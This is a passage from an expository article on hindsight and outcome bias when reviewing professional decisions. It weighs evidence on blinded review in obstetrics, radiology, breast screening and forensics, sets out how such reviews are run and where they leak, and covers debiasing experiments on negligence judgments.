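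The reviewers who knew the outcomes were therefore right that warning signs were often visible, but experienced colleagues would have recommended acting on them at that point in fewer than half of the cases. The comparison is inexact because the assessors saw a single hour of tracing and were under no pressure, whereas the staff at the bedside had been watching the labour develop. Farquhar and colleagues also do not match the two reviews case by case, so they cannot say how many criticisms a blinded panel would have withdrawn.

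The ten assessors also differed widely. One recommended immediate action for 23% of the affected babies and another for 57%. If a hospital relied on a single blinded reviewer, the verdict would be free of hindsight but would still depend heavily on which reviewer it chose.

### Scans read after the diagnosis

A finding on a scan can be almost invisible until someone knows it is there. This matters in malpractice cases because expert witnesses usually look at the scan after the patient's illness or injury has become plain. In *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) used a CT scan from a settled American lawsuit over a patient with major trauma. Four radiologists testifying for the plaintiff had identified three things that the original radiologist did not report. Two were fractures of the T3 and T10 vertebrae, in the upper and lower chest. The third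 was a one-millimetre widening of the joints at T10, and the lawsuit rested on it, according to Yee in *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*.

The researchers mixed this scan with five others to resemble the ordinary work of an emergency department, and sent the set to 31 radiologists. Yee reports that the radiologists believed the study was about individual radiologists' performance. None reported the widened joints or the fracture at T3, but 19 reported the fracture at T10.

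The result is strong evidence that few radiologists would have noticed the widening on this scan. If one in ten normally would, the chance that all 31 would miss it is only about 4%. The result does not completely clear the original radiologist, because 61% of the blinded readers saw a fracture that the original report left out. A court that had asked only about the widening would not have learned about the missed fracture.

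It is much less clear that knowledge of the outcome explains the gap between the witnesses and the panel. One side had hired the witnesses, presumably because their opinions helped its case, and they may have spent far longer on the scan than the panel did. Semelka and colleagues did not have a second group of radiologists read the same six scans after hearing about the injury, so their study cannot separate the effects of hindsight, payment and selection. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who lectures on malpractice, told Yee that it did not seem logical for four experts to see abnormalities that all 31 readers missed. He also called replacing expert witnesses with blinded panels impractical.

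In *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016) tested the same people with and without knowledge of the outcome. Twelve radiologists looked for tumours in 40 chest images, 20 of them abnormal, knowing only that the patients had been coughing for more than three weeks. Two weeks later they saw the same images again without realising they were the same. This time they read that all the images had been reported as normal, but that every patient had been diagnosed with a lung tumour six months later. They also read which lobe the tumour was in.

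In the second reading the radiologists located more of the real abnormalities. They also raised more false alarms inside the lobe they had been told about, and fewer outside it. Their ability to tell whether an image as a whole was normal or abnormal did not change.

These results suggest that the radiologists shifted their attention to the named lobe, and learning that the patient had cancer may have had little to do with it. The experiment is realistic, because an expert witness normally knows both the lobe and the diagnosis, but it does not separate their effects. A third reading that mentioned the later diagnosis without the lobe would have helped. In a blinded review, the location of a problem can reveal as much as the outcome does. A reviewer who is instructed to look closely at one image, one hour or one email already knows where the trouble was.

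Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Visual Hindsight Bias on Radiologist Perception*, measured how knowing about a nodule affects the ability to see it. Sixteen radiologists sharpened a heavily blurred chest image until they could find the nodule, then blurred it again until the nodule disappeared. The blur levels at which they found and lost the nodule differed significantly (p = 0.02), and the effect was greater for faint nodules. Experienced radiologists were no less affected than the others.

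After the researchers explained hindsight bias and asked the radiologists to counteract it, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.97). This is a better result than most warnings have achieved. But the warning always came in the second half of the experiment, after the radiologists had practised the task, and they could comply by declaring the nodule invisible a little earlier. The original difference might also have arisen without hindsight about a decision, because people tend to keep seeing a shape as it gradually fades, and the radiologists always sharpened the image before blurring it.

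### How many cancers did screening miss?

Breast-screening programmes have compared blinded and informed review on much larger numbers of real cases. These are interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening appointment. Programmes review the earlier mammograms to see how many showed something the screeners should have acted on.

In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six Norwegian radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 231 women with interval cancers. For the blinded review, the set also included cancers that screening had detected and 373 normal cases. Blinded radiologists classified 19.9% of the interval cancers as missed when working individually and 23.4% when working in pairs. Radiologists who were told about the cancers classified 35.9% as missed when working individually and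 33.8% when they had to agree as a group. For individual review, that difference amounts to 37 more of the 231 cases being classified as missed when the radiologists knew about the cancer.

The definition of "missed" mattered even more. The radiologists scored each mammogram from 1 to 5 for suspicion. When a cancer counted as missed if at least four of them gave a score of 2 or higher, which included "probably benign", the share missed was 16.8%. When the minimum score was raised to 4, for "probably malignant", the share fell to 1.3%. Blinding reviewers without setting this threshold may therefore leave the larger source of unfairness in place.

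Differences between panels can also be as large as the effect of blinding. Hovda (2022) reports a Norwegian review in which radiologists who knew about the cancers classified only 24% as missed, about the same share as the blinded pairs did in the earlier study.

*A blind review and an informed review of interval breast cancer cases* describes a Dutch programme in which the blinded review was almost the same as ordinary work. Radiologists from two other screening units received the earlier mammograms of 92 women among their normal daily cases. Both units picked up the same 15% of the cancers, and only one unit picked up a further 21%. In a separate informed review, radiologists classified 25% as screening errors and said that another 24% had shown minimal signs.

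At least one blinded reading had led to a recall in 74% of the cases that the informed reviewers called errors. Most of these judgements were therefore not products of hindsight, since a reader who did not know about the cancer had also found the mammogram suspicious. The case for error looks much weaker in the remaining quarter, where neither blinded reading had raised a concern.

### Two audits of breech births

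Most of these studies deal with a single image or tracing. Reviewers of a whole decision also have to weigh a patient's history, several people's actions and the timing of events. Plaum and colleagues suspect that their short case descriptions understated the bias, because a fuller file gives reviewers more ambiguous details to read as confirmation of a bad outcome. Reviews of real births in Norway and Denmark come closer to judging a whole decision.

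Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, studied births in which the baby was positioned bottom or feet first. They compared 19 hospital births after which the baby died with 29 similar ones after which the baby survived. Two obstetricians on the team read the full hospital records and knew the outcomes. Two others, from different hospitals, read detailed summaries that left out the baby's condition after birth. One of the obstetricians who knew the outcomes had written these summaries.

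The two blinded reviewers independently filled in a questionnaire on each birth. They noted departures from the national guidelines, said whether the care had been suboptimal and predicted whether the baby had died. They also said, for every birth, whether a planned caesarean would have prevented a death if there had been one. Asking this about every birth let them judge avoidability without learning which babies had died.

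All four obstetricians then met and agreed on a joint verdict. They judged care suboptimal in 7 of the 19 births that ended in death (37%) and in 2 of the 29 others (7%). In six of the seven, the fault was an inappropriate response to an abnormal heart tracing.

Bjellmo and colleagues published only the joint verdict, not how often the blinded and unblinded pairs had each called care suboptimal before the meeting. Without those figures, we can't tell how far the pairs differed, so the study is not the excellent test of blinding on real decisions that it could have been. The joint verdict was not blinded, since half of the people in the discussion knew which babies had died. Comparing the original questionnaires would still be useful, although one pair had read full records and the other only summaries.

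The joint verdict gives some reason for concern, because the two groups differed only in the judgments of suboptimal care, which Bjellmo and colleagues themselves call highly subjective. No hospital birth in either group breached the guidelines in force at the time. Under the stricter guidelines of 2014, 11% of the births that ended in death fell short, as did 14% of the others. The guidelines may not cover the errors that mattered, such as misreading a tracing. But knowing the outcome is also most likely to influence a judgment that has no fixed criteria.

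An earlier Danish audit did not tell any of its reviewers how the births had ended. In *Are intrapartum and neonatal deaths in breech delivery at term potentially avoidable?*, Krebs, Langhoff-Roos and Bødker (2002) gave 11 obstetricians written accounts of 12 breech births that ended in death and roughly twice as many that did not. Each account stopped when the baby was born as far as the navel. The reviewers criticised care during labour in 25% of the births that ended in death and 26% of the others. They criticised care during pregnancy more often in the births that ended in death (17%) than in the others (4%).

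Bjellmo and colleagues put the combined Danish figures at 42% for deaths and 30% for survivors, against 37% and 7% in their own study. They suggest that the lower figure for survivors reflects better care, since the Danish births took place between 1982 and 1992 and the Norwegian ones between 1999 and 2015. They may be right, but we would also expect this pattern if the outcome influenced some of the Norwegian reviewers, because criticism of care hardly fell for the babies who died and fell by three quarters for those who survived. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since there were only 12 deaths in one study and 19 in the other.

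The Danish reviewers also thought that a death would have been avoidable in 58% of the births where the baby died, but in only 17% of the others. They did not know which babies had died, though they could sometimes guess. Blinded reviewers can therefore still find more fault with cases that ended badly, and when they do, their criticism deserves more weight than if they had known the outcome.

### Are blinded verdicts more accurate?

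In one sense, knowing the outcome made Reif's participants more accurate. The babies with a very low pH had been short of oxygen, and more participants called their tracings pathological once they knew the outcome. Withholding the pH is therefore a mistake if the reviewer's task is to find out what was wrong with the baby. Under an at-the-time standard, however, the task is to say what a competent person would have made of the tracing during labour, when the pH was not available. The conference abstract of Reif's study concludes that expert witnesses must evaluate tracings strictly from this earlier point of view. Past results of instructing people to disregard an outcome suggest that expert witnesses will find this difficult unless someone withholds the pH.

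To show that blinding makes verdicts on decisions more accurate, researchers need an independent way of knowing the correct verdict. Written cases can provide one, because the researchers decide how good the care is. In the chest-pain case that Plaum and colleagues wrote with deliberately poor care, doctors who were not told the outcome were less likely to call the care adequate than those told of a good outcome. This is direct evidence that blinding made verdicts more accurate, here by making them less lenient, but it comes from one invented case.

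For real cases, the best available check is a judgment recorded before the outcome. Norwegian screening programmes have such judgments because two radiologists independently score every mammogram when it is taken. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?*, compared those scores with the later verdicts of reviewers who knew about the cancers. At least one of the original radiologists had marked the mammogram as suspicious in 21% of the interval cancers that the reviewers called missed, and in 8% of those that the reviewers thought had not been visible.

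The informed reviewers were therefore seeing something real. Yet in 79% of the interval cancers they called missed, both of the original radiologists had seen nothing suspicious. This suggests that an ordinary competent reader would not have noticed many of these cancers, and a blinded panel could help to identify those cancers. It does not prove the reviewers wrong, because two people can make the same mistake.

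Blinding reviewers to each other's opinions has had a stricter test than blinding them to outcomes. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity* describes a screening programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second knew the first one's decision only in alternate months. The researchers followed the women for two years to find out who had cancer. The programme detected a larger share of cancers when the second reader did not know the first decision. It also referred more women for further tests, 3.3% compared with 2.8%, and more of them turned out to be healthy. Since the programme referred every woman on whom the two readers disagreed, part of the gain may have come from more frequent disagreement.

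### Does blinded review lead to better care?

The experiments on tracings and scans ended with the reviewers' verdicts, so they cannot show whether anyone later made better decisions. The Dutch screening study, which did cover later practice, found that radiologists recalled more women for further tests during and after the reviews, and that the number of false positives also rose. The radiologists may have become more alert, or only more cautious after seeing the cancers that had been missed. Because they had taken part in both a blinded and an informed review, and there was no comparison group, the change provides little evidence about the effect of blinding in particular.

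Blinded review should arguably help people learn, because it works best when the files include cases that ended well. An organisation that reviews only its disasters never examines poor decisions that happened to do no harm. The Danish obstetricians found fault with care during labour in about a quarter of the births after which the baby survived, and an ordinary inquiry would not have examined any of those cases. *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians' assessment of care quality* (2019) raises the same concern about reviews of hospital notes. Doctors were sometimes much more critical of identical care when the patient died, so reviewers may miss errors in the care of patients who survive, and nobody will learn from them.

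Informed review is useful for teaching. A radiologist who knows where a tumour later appeared can study the faint signs that preceded it and perhaps recognise them next time, even if no fair reviewer would blame a colleague for missing them. For this reason the Norwegian study of the 231 interval cancers recommends both kinds of review. The blinded reading has to come first, because a reviewer cannot unlearn the outcome.

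## How is a blinded review run, and when does blinding fail?

A blinded review divides the work between an organiser, who knows how the case ended and prepares the file, and reviewers, who judge the decision without knowing the outcome. Most of the other rules are meant to keep the reviewers from learning it. No profession has settled on a standard version, but hospitals, courts and crime laboratories have each developed parts of one.

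### From the cut-off point to the final verdict

Suppose a hospital wants to review a doctor's decision to send a man with back pain home from the emergency department at 11.40 pm. He died the next day of a burst artery. The organiser first sets a cut-off point at the moment of decision and leaves any later information out of the reviewers' file. This excludes a blood result from midnight but not one that reached the computer at 11.20, even if the doctor never opened it, because the at-the-time standard covers what the doctor could reasonably have found out. Many decisions have no single moment. If the doctor had three chances to order a scan, the organiser should set a cut-off at each of them, since choosing only one would reveal where the problem occurred.

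Someone outside the panel then removes everything that came later. The death certificate is easy to find, but a note the doctor wrote the next morning, or a file name containing the word "complaint", reveals just as much. Following a fixed rule helps, such as keeping every document dated before the cut-off, as does copying the originals instead of summarising them.

Reviewers who receive a single file will assume that the case ended badly, so the organiser mixes it with comparable cases that ended well. Robinson and Mehta (2021), in *Bias in Radiology Litigation*, describe three ways of doing this with a disputed scan. In one, an intermediary slips the scan into a radiologist's daily work, so that the radiologist doesn't know a review is under way. This is the most realistic test, but hospital systems generally don't allow false patient details, and someone would have to play the referring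 doctor if the radiologist phoned.

In the two easier versions, the intermediary hides the scan in a small set of similar ones and tells the radiologist that at least one is the subject of a lawsuit. The radiologist either interprets every scan afresh or reads each one with its original report and judges whether the report was good enough. Robinson and Mehta run a company that sells both services, which they say lawyers have used in more than 130 lawsuits. They also say that lawyers and radiologists found the process reliable, but this is the sellers' own account and doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

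For the man with back pain, reviewers can likewise say what they would have done at 11.40 or judge whether sending him home was acceptable. The first approach keeps the doctor's decision from influencing them, but on its own it can't establish whether that decision was acceptable, because a reviewer who would have ordered a scan may still think it reasonable not to.

Each reviewer writes down a verdict, the reasons for it and a level of confidence before talking to the others. Otherwise, a reviewer who has guessed the outcome could sway the panel. The organiser reveals what happened only after every reviewer has submitted a verdict. Reviewers may then revise their verdicts, but the organiser keeps the originals and logs each change with the reason for it.

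### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists call this kind of arrangement sequential unmasking. Reviewers receive information in stages and record their judgment before each new stage. Forensic scientists developed it for examiners who compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, with a sample from a suspect. The examiner needs both, so nobody can withhold the suspect's print altogether. But someone who sees the clear print first may start to find its features in the smudge. Sequential unmasking therefore requires the examiner to analyse and document the smudge before seeing the suspect's print.

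The original 2008 proposal let examiners change their first analysis freely, provided they documented the changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and co-authors, 2015) points out that documenting a biased change only makes it easier to see. Its stricter version asks examiners to state their confidence at the first stage and limits what they can change later. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It could also treat tentative and confident judgments differently, and have a second, blinded examiner check any change to a confident one. A review panel could easily adopt this last rule for cases where a reviewer who was sure that the doctor acted reasonably changes that verdict after learning of the death.

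Good evidence shows that irrelevant information affects forensic examiners. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Dror (2025) reports in *Biased and Biasing* that fingerprint experts learn about the suspect's criminal history in more than 40% of cases.

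The evidence on staged disclosure is less encouraging. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, recruited 252 people through a professional association of medical examiners and showed them four deaths, each from a single gunshot. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but the background story and pictures of the scene pointed to suicide for some participants and homicide for others. Some participants saw the autopsy photographs first, and others saw the story first. After each stage, they recorded a verdict that they could not later change.

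In one case, 20 people who had seen only the autopsy photographs called the death a homicide and nobody called it a suicide. After the same group read a story that pointed to suicide, 19 called it a suicide and 2 called it a homicide. Across all four cases, participants changed 45.4% of their first verdicts when the story came second and 16.3% when the photographs came second.

Putting the story last may even have increased its influence on the final verdict. Among people who read the suicide story last, 94 final verdicts were suicide and 5 were homicide, compared with 59 and 20 among those who read it first. Changing a verdict because of the story was not necessarily a mistake, because an autopsy often cannot show who fired the gun. Many participants also skipped questions, leaving between 35% and 56% of answers missing, depending on the group and case. Still, the experiment suggests that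 recording a first verdict preserves it but does not stop the story from influencing the final one. A panel should therefore treat the blinded verdict as its finding on the decision and report any later change separately.

Later versions of the method also rank the information within each stage. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* advises examiners to start with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. In the back-pain case, this would mean reading the blood results before a colleague's opinion of them. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turned these criteria into a worksheet for real cases. At the time, according to the forensic statistics centre CSAFE, its developers were still looking for laboratories to help test how well it worked.

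### Conferences that hold back the ending

Many hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, regular meetings at which doctors discuss cases that went wrong. At some of these, the presenter also discloses the case in stages. In the emergency department described in *Year-to-year trends in emergency medicine morbidity and mortality cases* (2019), the junior doctor who treated the patient presents events in order, with the time of each, to colleagues who do not know the outcome and who ask questions as the case unfolds. The department covers two or three cases in a weekly one-hour meeting, and discussed 350 in four years.

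The blinding is fairly weak. The committee that refers cases looks for serious harm, unexplained deaths and dramatic illnesses, so the audience can reasonably expect a bad outcome. All the department's senior doctors take part in the first screening of cases, and some may recognise the case being presented. The presenter knows the outcome and may linger on the detail that turned out to matter. The study counted which medical complaints came up each year and did not compare blinded conferences with open ones, so it cannot show whether withholding the outcome made the discussion fairer.

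*Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* (Waliany, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a Stanford course in which a facilitator revealed real cases step by step to a physician and medical students who had not seen them before. Many of the patients had long-running conditions such as diabetes, so a case's selection did not imply that someone had made a mistake. Students reported learning more about how doctors reason, but nobody tested whether they judged past decisions more fairly. One of the fifteen physicians invited to lead a discussion declined because they were reluctant to do it blinded. Reviewers may be reluctant too, because a blinded verdict can look foolish once everyone knows the answer.

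### Dividing up what people know

The legal scholar Christopher Robertson describes blinding as a way of dividing up a task. An institution may need information that would bias some of its members, so it divides the work and gives each person only the information their part requires. In a blinded review, the reviewers need the file but not the outcome, while whoever decides on compensation may need both. Robertson (2016), in *Why Blinding?*, contrasts this with prohibitions, appeals to professionalism and the disclosure of interests. A reviewer who has promised to be professional, or has disclosed a conflict, still has the biasing information.

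Knowing who is paying may also bias a reviewer. *Expert Witness Blinding Strategies to Mitigate Bias in Radiology Malpractice Cases* (Durand and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on expert witnesses, lists hindsight and outcome bias alongside the effects of how lawyers choose experts, pay them and draw them into a team. These problems need separate remedies, because hiding only the client's identity or only the patient's outcome may leave the expert biased by the other.

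In *Blind Expertise* (2010), Robertson proposes that lawyers pay an intermediary to choose a qualified expert, who reviews the case without learning which side asked. In *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, he explains how a disclosure rule discourages lawyers from shopping for opinions. A lawyer who dislikes the blinded opinion may keep it private and hire an ordinary expert, but a lawyer who uses a blinded opinion at trial has to disclose every other blinded opinion obtained on the same question. Organisations that commission reviews of their own decisions need a similar rule, because otherwise they could pay for five blinded reviews and publish only the most favourable one.

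Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. In some versions, one expert did not know which side had requested the opinion. Jurors found the blinded experts more credible, and having one roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called the expert. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found negligence. From that baseline, doubling the plaintiff's odds would raise the figure to about 63%, and doubling the defendant's odds would lower it to about 30%.

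This is evidence that blinded experts are persuasive, not that they are more accurate. In Robertson and Yokum's case, the care was negligent by design, so a blinded expert for the defence made jurors less likely to reach the right verdict. A badly run blinded review could do harm in the same way, because people will give its conclusion extra weight.

### How the ending leaks out

Reviewers can often infer a bad outcome from the request for a review. Hugh and Tracy (2002), in *Hindsight bias in medicolegal expert reports*, quote a radiologist who, on receiving X-rays from a lawyer, wonders only what someone missed. They conclude that withholding the outcome reduces hindsight bias but does not eliminate it. Mixing in other cases helps only if those cases are just as ambiguous. If nine patients have plainly strained a muscle and the tenth has odd blood results, reviewers will know which case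 prompted the review. Forensic researchers recommend a similar safeguard, the evidence line-up, in which an examiner has to pick the sample that matches the trace from among several decoys. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it as one of several methods that laboratories should combine.

The person who prepares the file can also reveal the outcome unintentionally, because knowing it affects which details seem worth including. The summaries in the Norwegian audit of breech births carried this risk. Copying whole documents reduces the problem. One person could also remove the later material before a second person, who does not know the outcome, chooses what to include.

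Famous cases are almost impossible to disguise, because a specialist will recognise a well-known accident from its technical details even if the organiser changes the names and dates. The panel then has to use methods that work when reviewers know the outcome. With less famous cases, the organiser can check for leaks by asking reviewers, after they have given their verdicts, whether they recognised the case and what they think happened. A correct guess does not prove a leak, since the file may have contained real signs of danger. But if reviewers are sure of details they could not have learned from the file, the organiser should set their verdicts aside.

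Removing too much can hide what the doctor knew at the time. The man with back pain may have refused a scan, and the doctor may have recorded this only in the note written the next morning. If the organiser discards the whole note, blinded reviewers will criticise the doctor for not offering a scan. If the organiser adds the refusal to the file, the review relies on an account the doctor wrote later, possibly after learning of the death. This problem is common in written records. Robinson and Mehta consider blinding impractical in most medical cases but treat radiology as an exception, because reviewers can examine the disputed scan itself.

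Some forensic scientists object to blinding more generally because they say context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a modelling study by William Thompson in reply. Irrelevant information can lead an examiner to declare a match on weaker evidence, and Thompson found that this can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. This is a convincing reason to withhold information that has no bearing on the task, such as photographs of a murder victim when the examiner is comparing fingerprints, but it is not a reason to withhold anything that the original decision maker used.

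Courts may also resist when professional bodies call for blinded review. Since 1998, guidelines from the College of American Pathologists and the American Society of Cytopathology have called on pathologists to review a disputed cervical smear blind before testifying about it. In 2014 a US appeals court held that the guidelines intruded on the courts' authority to decide questions about expert testimony. *Pap test litigation* (Paxton, CAP Today, 2015) reports that the College kept them anyway.

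### Disagreement that has nothing to do with the ending

Reviewers' judgements also vary when their knowledge of the outcome stays the same. At the university hospital in Maastricht, a committee of specialists reviews the records of patients who died, looking for harm caused by care. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had the committee judge 50 of these records again without access to its earlier conclusions. The two rounds agreed on whether care had caused harm in 82% of cases. In the 23 cases where judgements of whether the harm was preventable could also be compared, the rounds agreed in only 15 (65%).

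The 65% agreement between rounds overstates the committee's consistency, because some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The committee called the harm preventable in 17 of the 23 cases in the first round and 11 in the second. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those totals would agree about 49% of the time. The committee's agreement was 16 percentage points above that, out of a possible 51, which gives a kappa of 0.32. Kappa was 0.64 for whether harm had occurred at all.

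With so few cases, the true kappa for preventability could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.65. Some members may also have remembered cases from the first round, which would make the committee look more consistent than it was. Hindsight does not explain the changes between rounds, because the committee knew both times that every patient had died. When a different specialist presented the case the second time, kappa for preventability was only 0.03.

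Klein and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition. The committee counted harm as preventable if it seemed, in retrospect, that certain measures could have prevented it. Applying this test requires hindsight, so hiding the outcome from a panel that uses it would make little sense. A question about what a competent doctor would have done at 11.40 pm is easier to answer consistently and fits the at-the-time standard.

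Discussion does not reliably bring reviewers into agreement either. Klein and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which kappa rose only from 0.36 to 0.40 after pairs of reviewers had talked. Record review is still the gold standard for research on medical harm, according to Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, so hospitals cannot easily switch to a better method. A panel should therefore have several reviewers and publish how they split. If three out of five would have ordered a scan, a single verdict of "substandard" hides that two competent reviewers disagreed.

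### When the outcome is fair evidence

Blinding withholds information, and some of that information may be relevant. Suppose that 20% of a certain type of decision are careless, and that harm follows 15% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, the numbers would be:

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm followed | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| No harm followed | 170 | 760 | 930 |
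| All decisions | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 70 decisions that led to harm, 30 (about 43%) were careless and 40 were careful. A reviewer who knows only that a decision led to harm should therefore raise the probability that it was careless from 20% to 43%. The decision is still more likely to have been careful. A good outcome should lower the probability of carelessness only slightly, from 20% to 18%.

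The outcome usually matters less once the reviewer has read a full file. In this example, harm is three times as common after careless decisions, so learning of harm triples the odds of carelessness. Suppose the file shows sound reasoning, and the reviewer puts the probability of carelessness at 2%. Learning of the harm should then raise that probability only to about 6%, even if carelessness would still triple the risk in a case like this. If the file is truly complete, it should not raise the probability at all, as Baron and Hershey argue.

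People do not adjust their judgments by the right amount when they learn the outcome, though. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared people's judgments of auditor negligence with the probabilities implied by those people's prior beliefs. People overreacted to a bad outcome when the implied probability of negligence was fairly low and underreacted when it was fairly high. On these results, blinding is most valuable when the file shows little wrong, because knowing the outcome would mislead reviewers most in those cases.

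In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that the outcome can be relevant even when the file looks complete, because reviewers can misread evidence and learning what happened may help to correct them. For example, a reviewer may not remember which of two versions of a statistical formula is right, when one makes a patient's cancer almost certain and the other makes it almost impossible. If the patient turns out to have cancer, the reviewer has reason to think that the first version is right. Hedden concludes that hiding outcomes from jurors may be a step in the wrong direction, though he accepts that people can overreact to outcomes.

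This is a sound point about what the evidence supported, but the at-the-time standard concerns what a competent person would have made of it. If five blinded specialists all misread the same blood results, their mistake shows that competent people could misread them. Telling the specialists the outcome might correct their reading, but the review would lose this evidence of how competent people read the results without knowing the outcome.

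Hedden's stronger argument is that a bad outcome is some evidence of warnings the reviewer has not seen, because a file rarely contains everything that a railway employee or a therapist noticed at the time. This is a good reason to reveal the outcome once the blinded verdicts are in. In the back-pain case, learning the cause of death might prompt someone to look for the ambulance crew's notes and find that the man had mentioned a brother who died of the same thing. If the crew handed over those notes at 10 pm, the notes belong in the file, and the organiser can send the corrected file to new reviewers who do not know the outcome. If a reviewer's only reason for changing the verdict is that the man died, the original verdict should stand.

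## What can be done when the outcome cannot be hidden?

Some reviewers are bound to know how a case ended. Members of an inquiry into a famous disaster will have read about it, and most courts hear about the injury early in a trial. Legal training does not prevent hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan, in which 84 German judges read a criminal case with or without its outcome. Those who knew about the harm thought it had been more foreseeable and more often found the defendant negligent. The judges were fairly new, with one to eight years of trial experience.

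Whoever runs the review can still change what reviewers read alongside the outcome, or narrow the question they have to answer.

### A flood at a strawberry farm

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants and tested several defences on the same story, which makes the defences easier to compare. In the main story, Ms Russel, a strawberry grower, houses her pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version, the river stays low all season. In the other, an unforeseen downpour floods the houses overnight and kills a worker and his two children.

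Participants rated how likely a flood had been and whether Russel had good reasons to expect no flood. They also rated whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness) or should have been (negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved. In the first experiment, 169 people each read one ending, and those who read about the deaths judged her more harshly on every measure. The table gives the size of that difference (Cohen's d) and the results for two of the defences.

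| Judgment | No defence | Participants rated the risk before learning the outcome | An expert put the risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Good reasons to expect no flood | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Recklessness | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The outcome seems to have increased blame mostly by changing how people saw the risk. People who read about the flood thought Russel had less reason to feel safe, so they considered her more negligent and blamed her more. This suggests a defence could reduce blame by preventing the outcome from changing the perceived risk. It would reduce punishment less, because about two thirds of the outcome's effect on punishment did not depend on perceived risk or negligence. Similarly, participants in Nobes et al. (2023) usually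 chose heavy punishment only when the person had been negligent and the result was bad.

### Rating the risk before learning the outcome

In another experiment, 175 people estimated the risk of a flood before learning the outcome, then rated it again afterwards, along with negligence and other measures. Making the earlier estimate helped only a little. The outcome's effect on negligence ratings fell from 0.61 to 0.46, and none of the reductions on any measure was statistically significant.

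The method did better in a second story, in which a man tests a repaired car by speeding through a normally deserted intersection. He either meets nobody or hits another car and injures its driver. When participants had rated the risk beforehand, the ending no longer had a significant effect on perceived probability or negligence. But its effect on blame did not shrink; it was 0.68 with the early rating and 0.52 without it. Across both stories, early ratings significantly reduced the ending's effect on punishment and on whether participants thought the person had good reasons to feel safe, but not on probability, negligence or blame.

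An early rating also requires someone to withhold the outcome until the rating is made, which Kneer and Skoczeń think would be hard to arrange in court. Where this is possible, the early rating is more useful as a finding in its own right than as a way to keep later judgments steady.

### Showing the ending that did not happen

Reviewers who know the outcome can still read about a different one, which is a form of consider-the-opposite that doesn't require them to invent the alternative. In their next experiment, Kneer and Skoczeń gave some of their 321 participants both endings of the flood story, then told them which had occurred. The outcome's effect on blame was 0.94 among people who read only one ending and 0.48 among those who read both. The effect on punishment fell from 1.22 to 0.44, and the effects on probability and negligence were no longer significant.

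The reduction in blame may be smaller than it looks. The first experiment used the same story with one ending and found an effect of 0.70 rather than 0.94, and 0.48 is about a third lower than 0.70. In the flood experiment alone, the reduction also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066), although it was significant when Kneer and Skoczeń combined both stories (p = 0.009).

Reviewers can also consider what might have gone wrong if the decision maker had chosen differently. This is the remedy that worked on judges in the 1997 auditor experiment by Anderson, Jennings and colleagues. Gordon (2014) explains in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* that the judges had to list everyone who would have suffered if the auditor had made the opposite assessment and been wrong. For example, an auditor who wrongly predicts that a healthy company will fail can hurt its staff, lenders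 and owners. A reviewer of Russel's decision might imagine that she had paid for flood protection, the river had stayed low, and a faulty stove in one of the old kitchens had started a fatal fire.

Gordon suggests that a bad alternative outcome offsets the influence of a real disaster better than a harmless alternative does, because people react more strongly to bad news. But the judges did not estimate any probabilities, so it is unclear whether they saw the earlier risk more clearly or only found the auditor easier to excuse.

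### Asking someone else to estimate the earlier risk

The best results came from giving participants a figure for the risk. In this experiment, 169 people read that the case had gone to court and that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The ending of the story then made almost no difference to how likely they thought a flood was (d = 0.10).

Kneer and Skoczeń's conclusion that the expert's figure cancels out hindsight bias is too strong. More than half of the participants still put the probability above 5%, though they had just read the figure. The remaining effect on negligence (0.28) was not statistically significant, but an experiment of this size would miss a true effect that large about half the time.

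A risk figure also does little to reduce outcome bias, as Baron and Hershey showed with the bypass case. This may be why a small effect on blame remained in both the flood story (0.38) and the car story (0.40).

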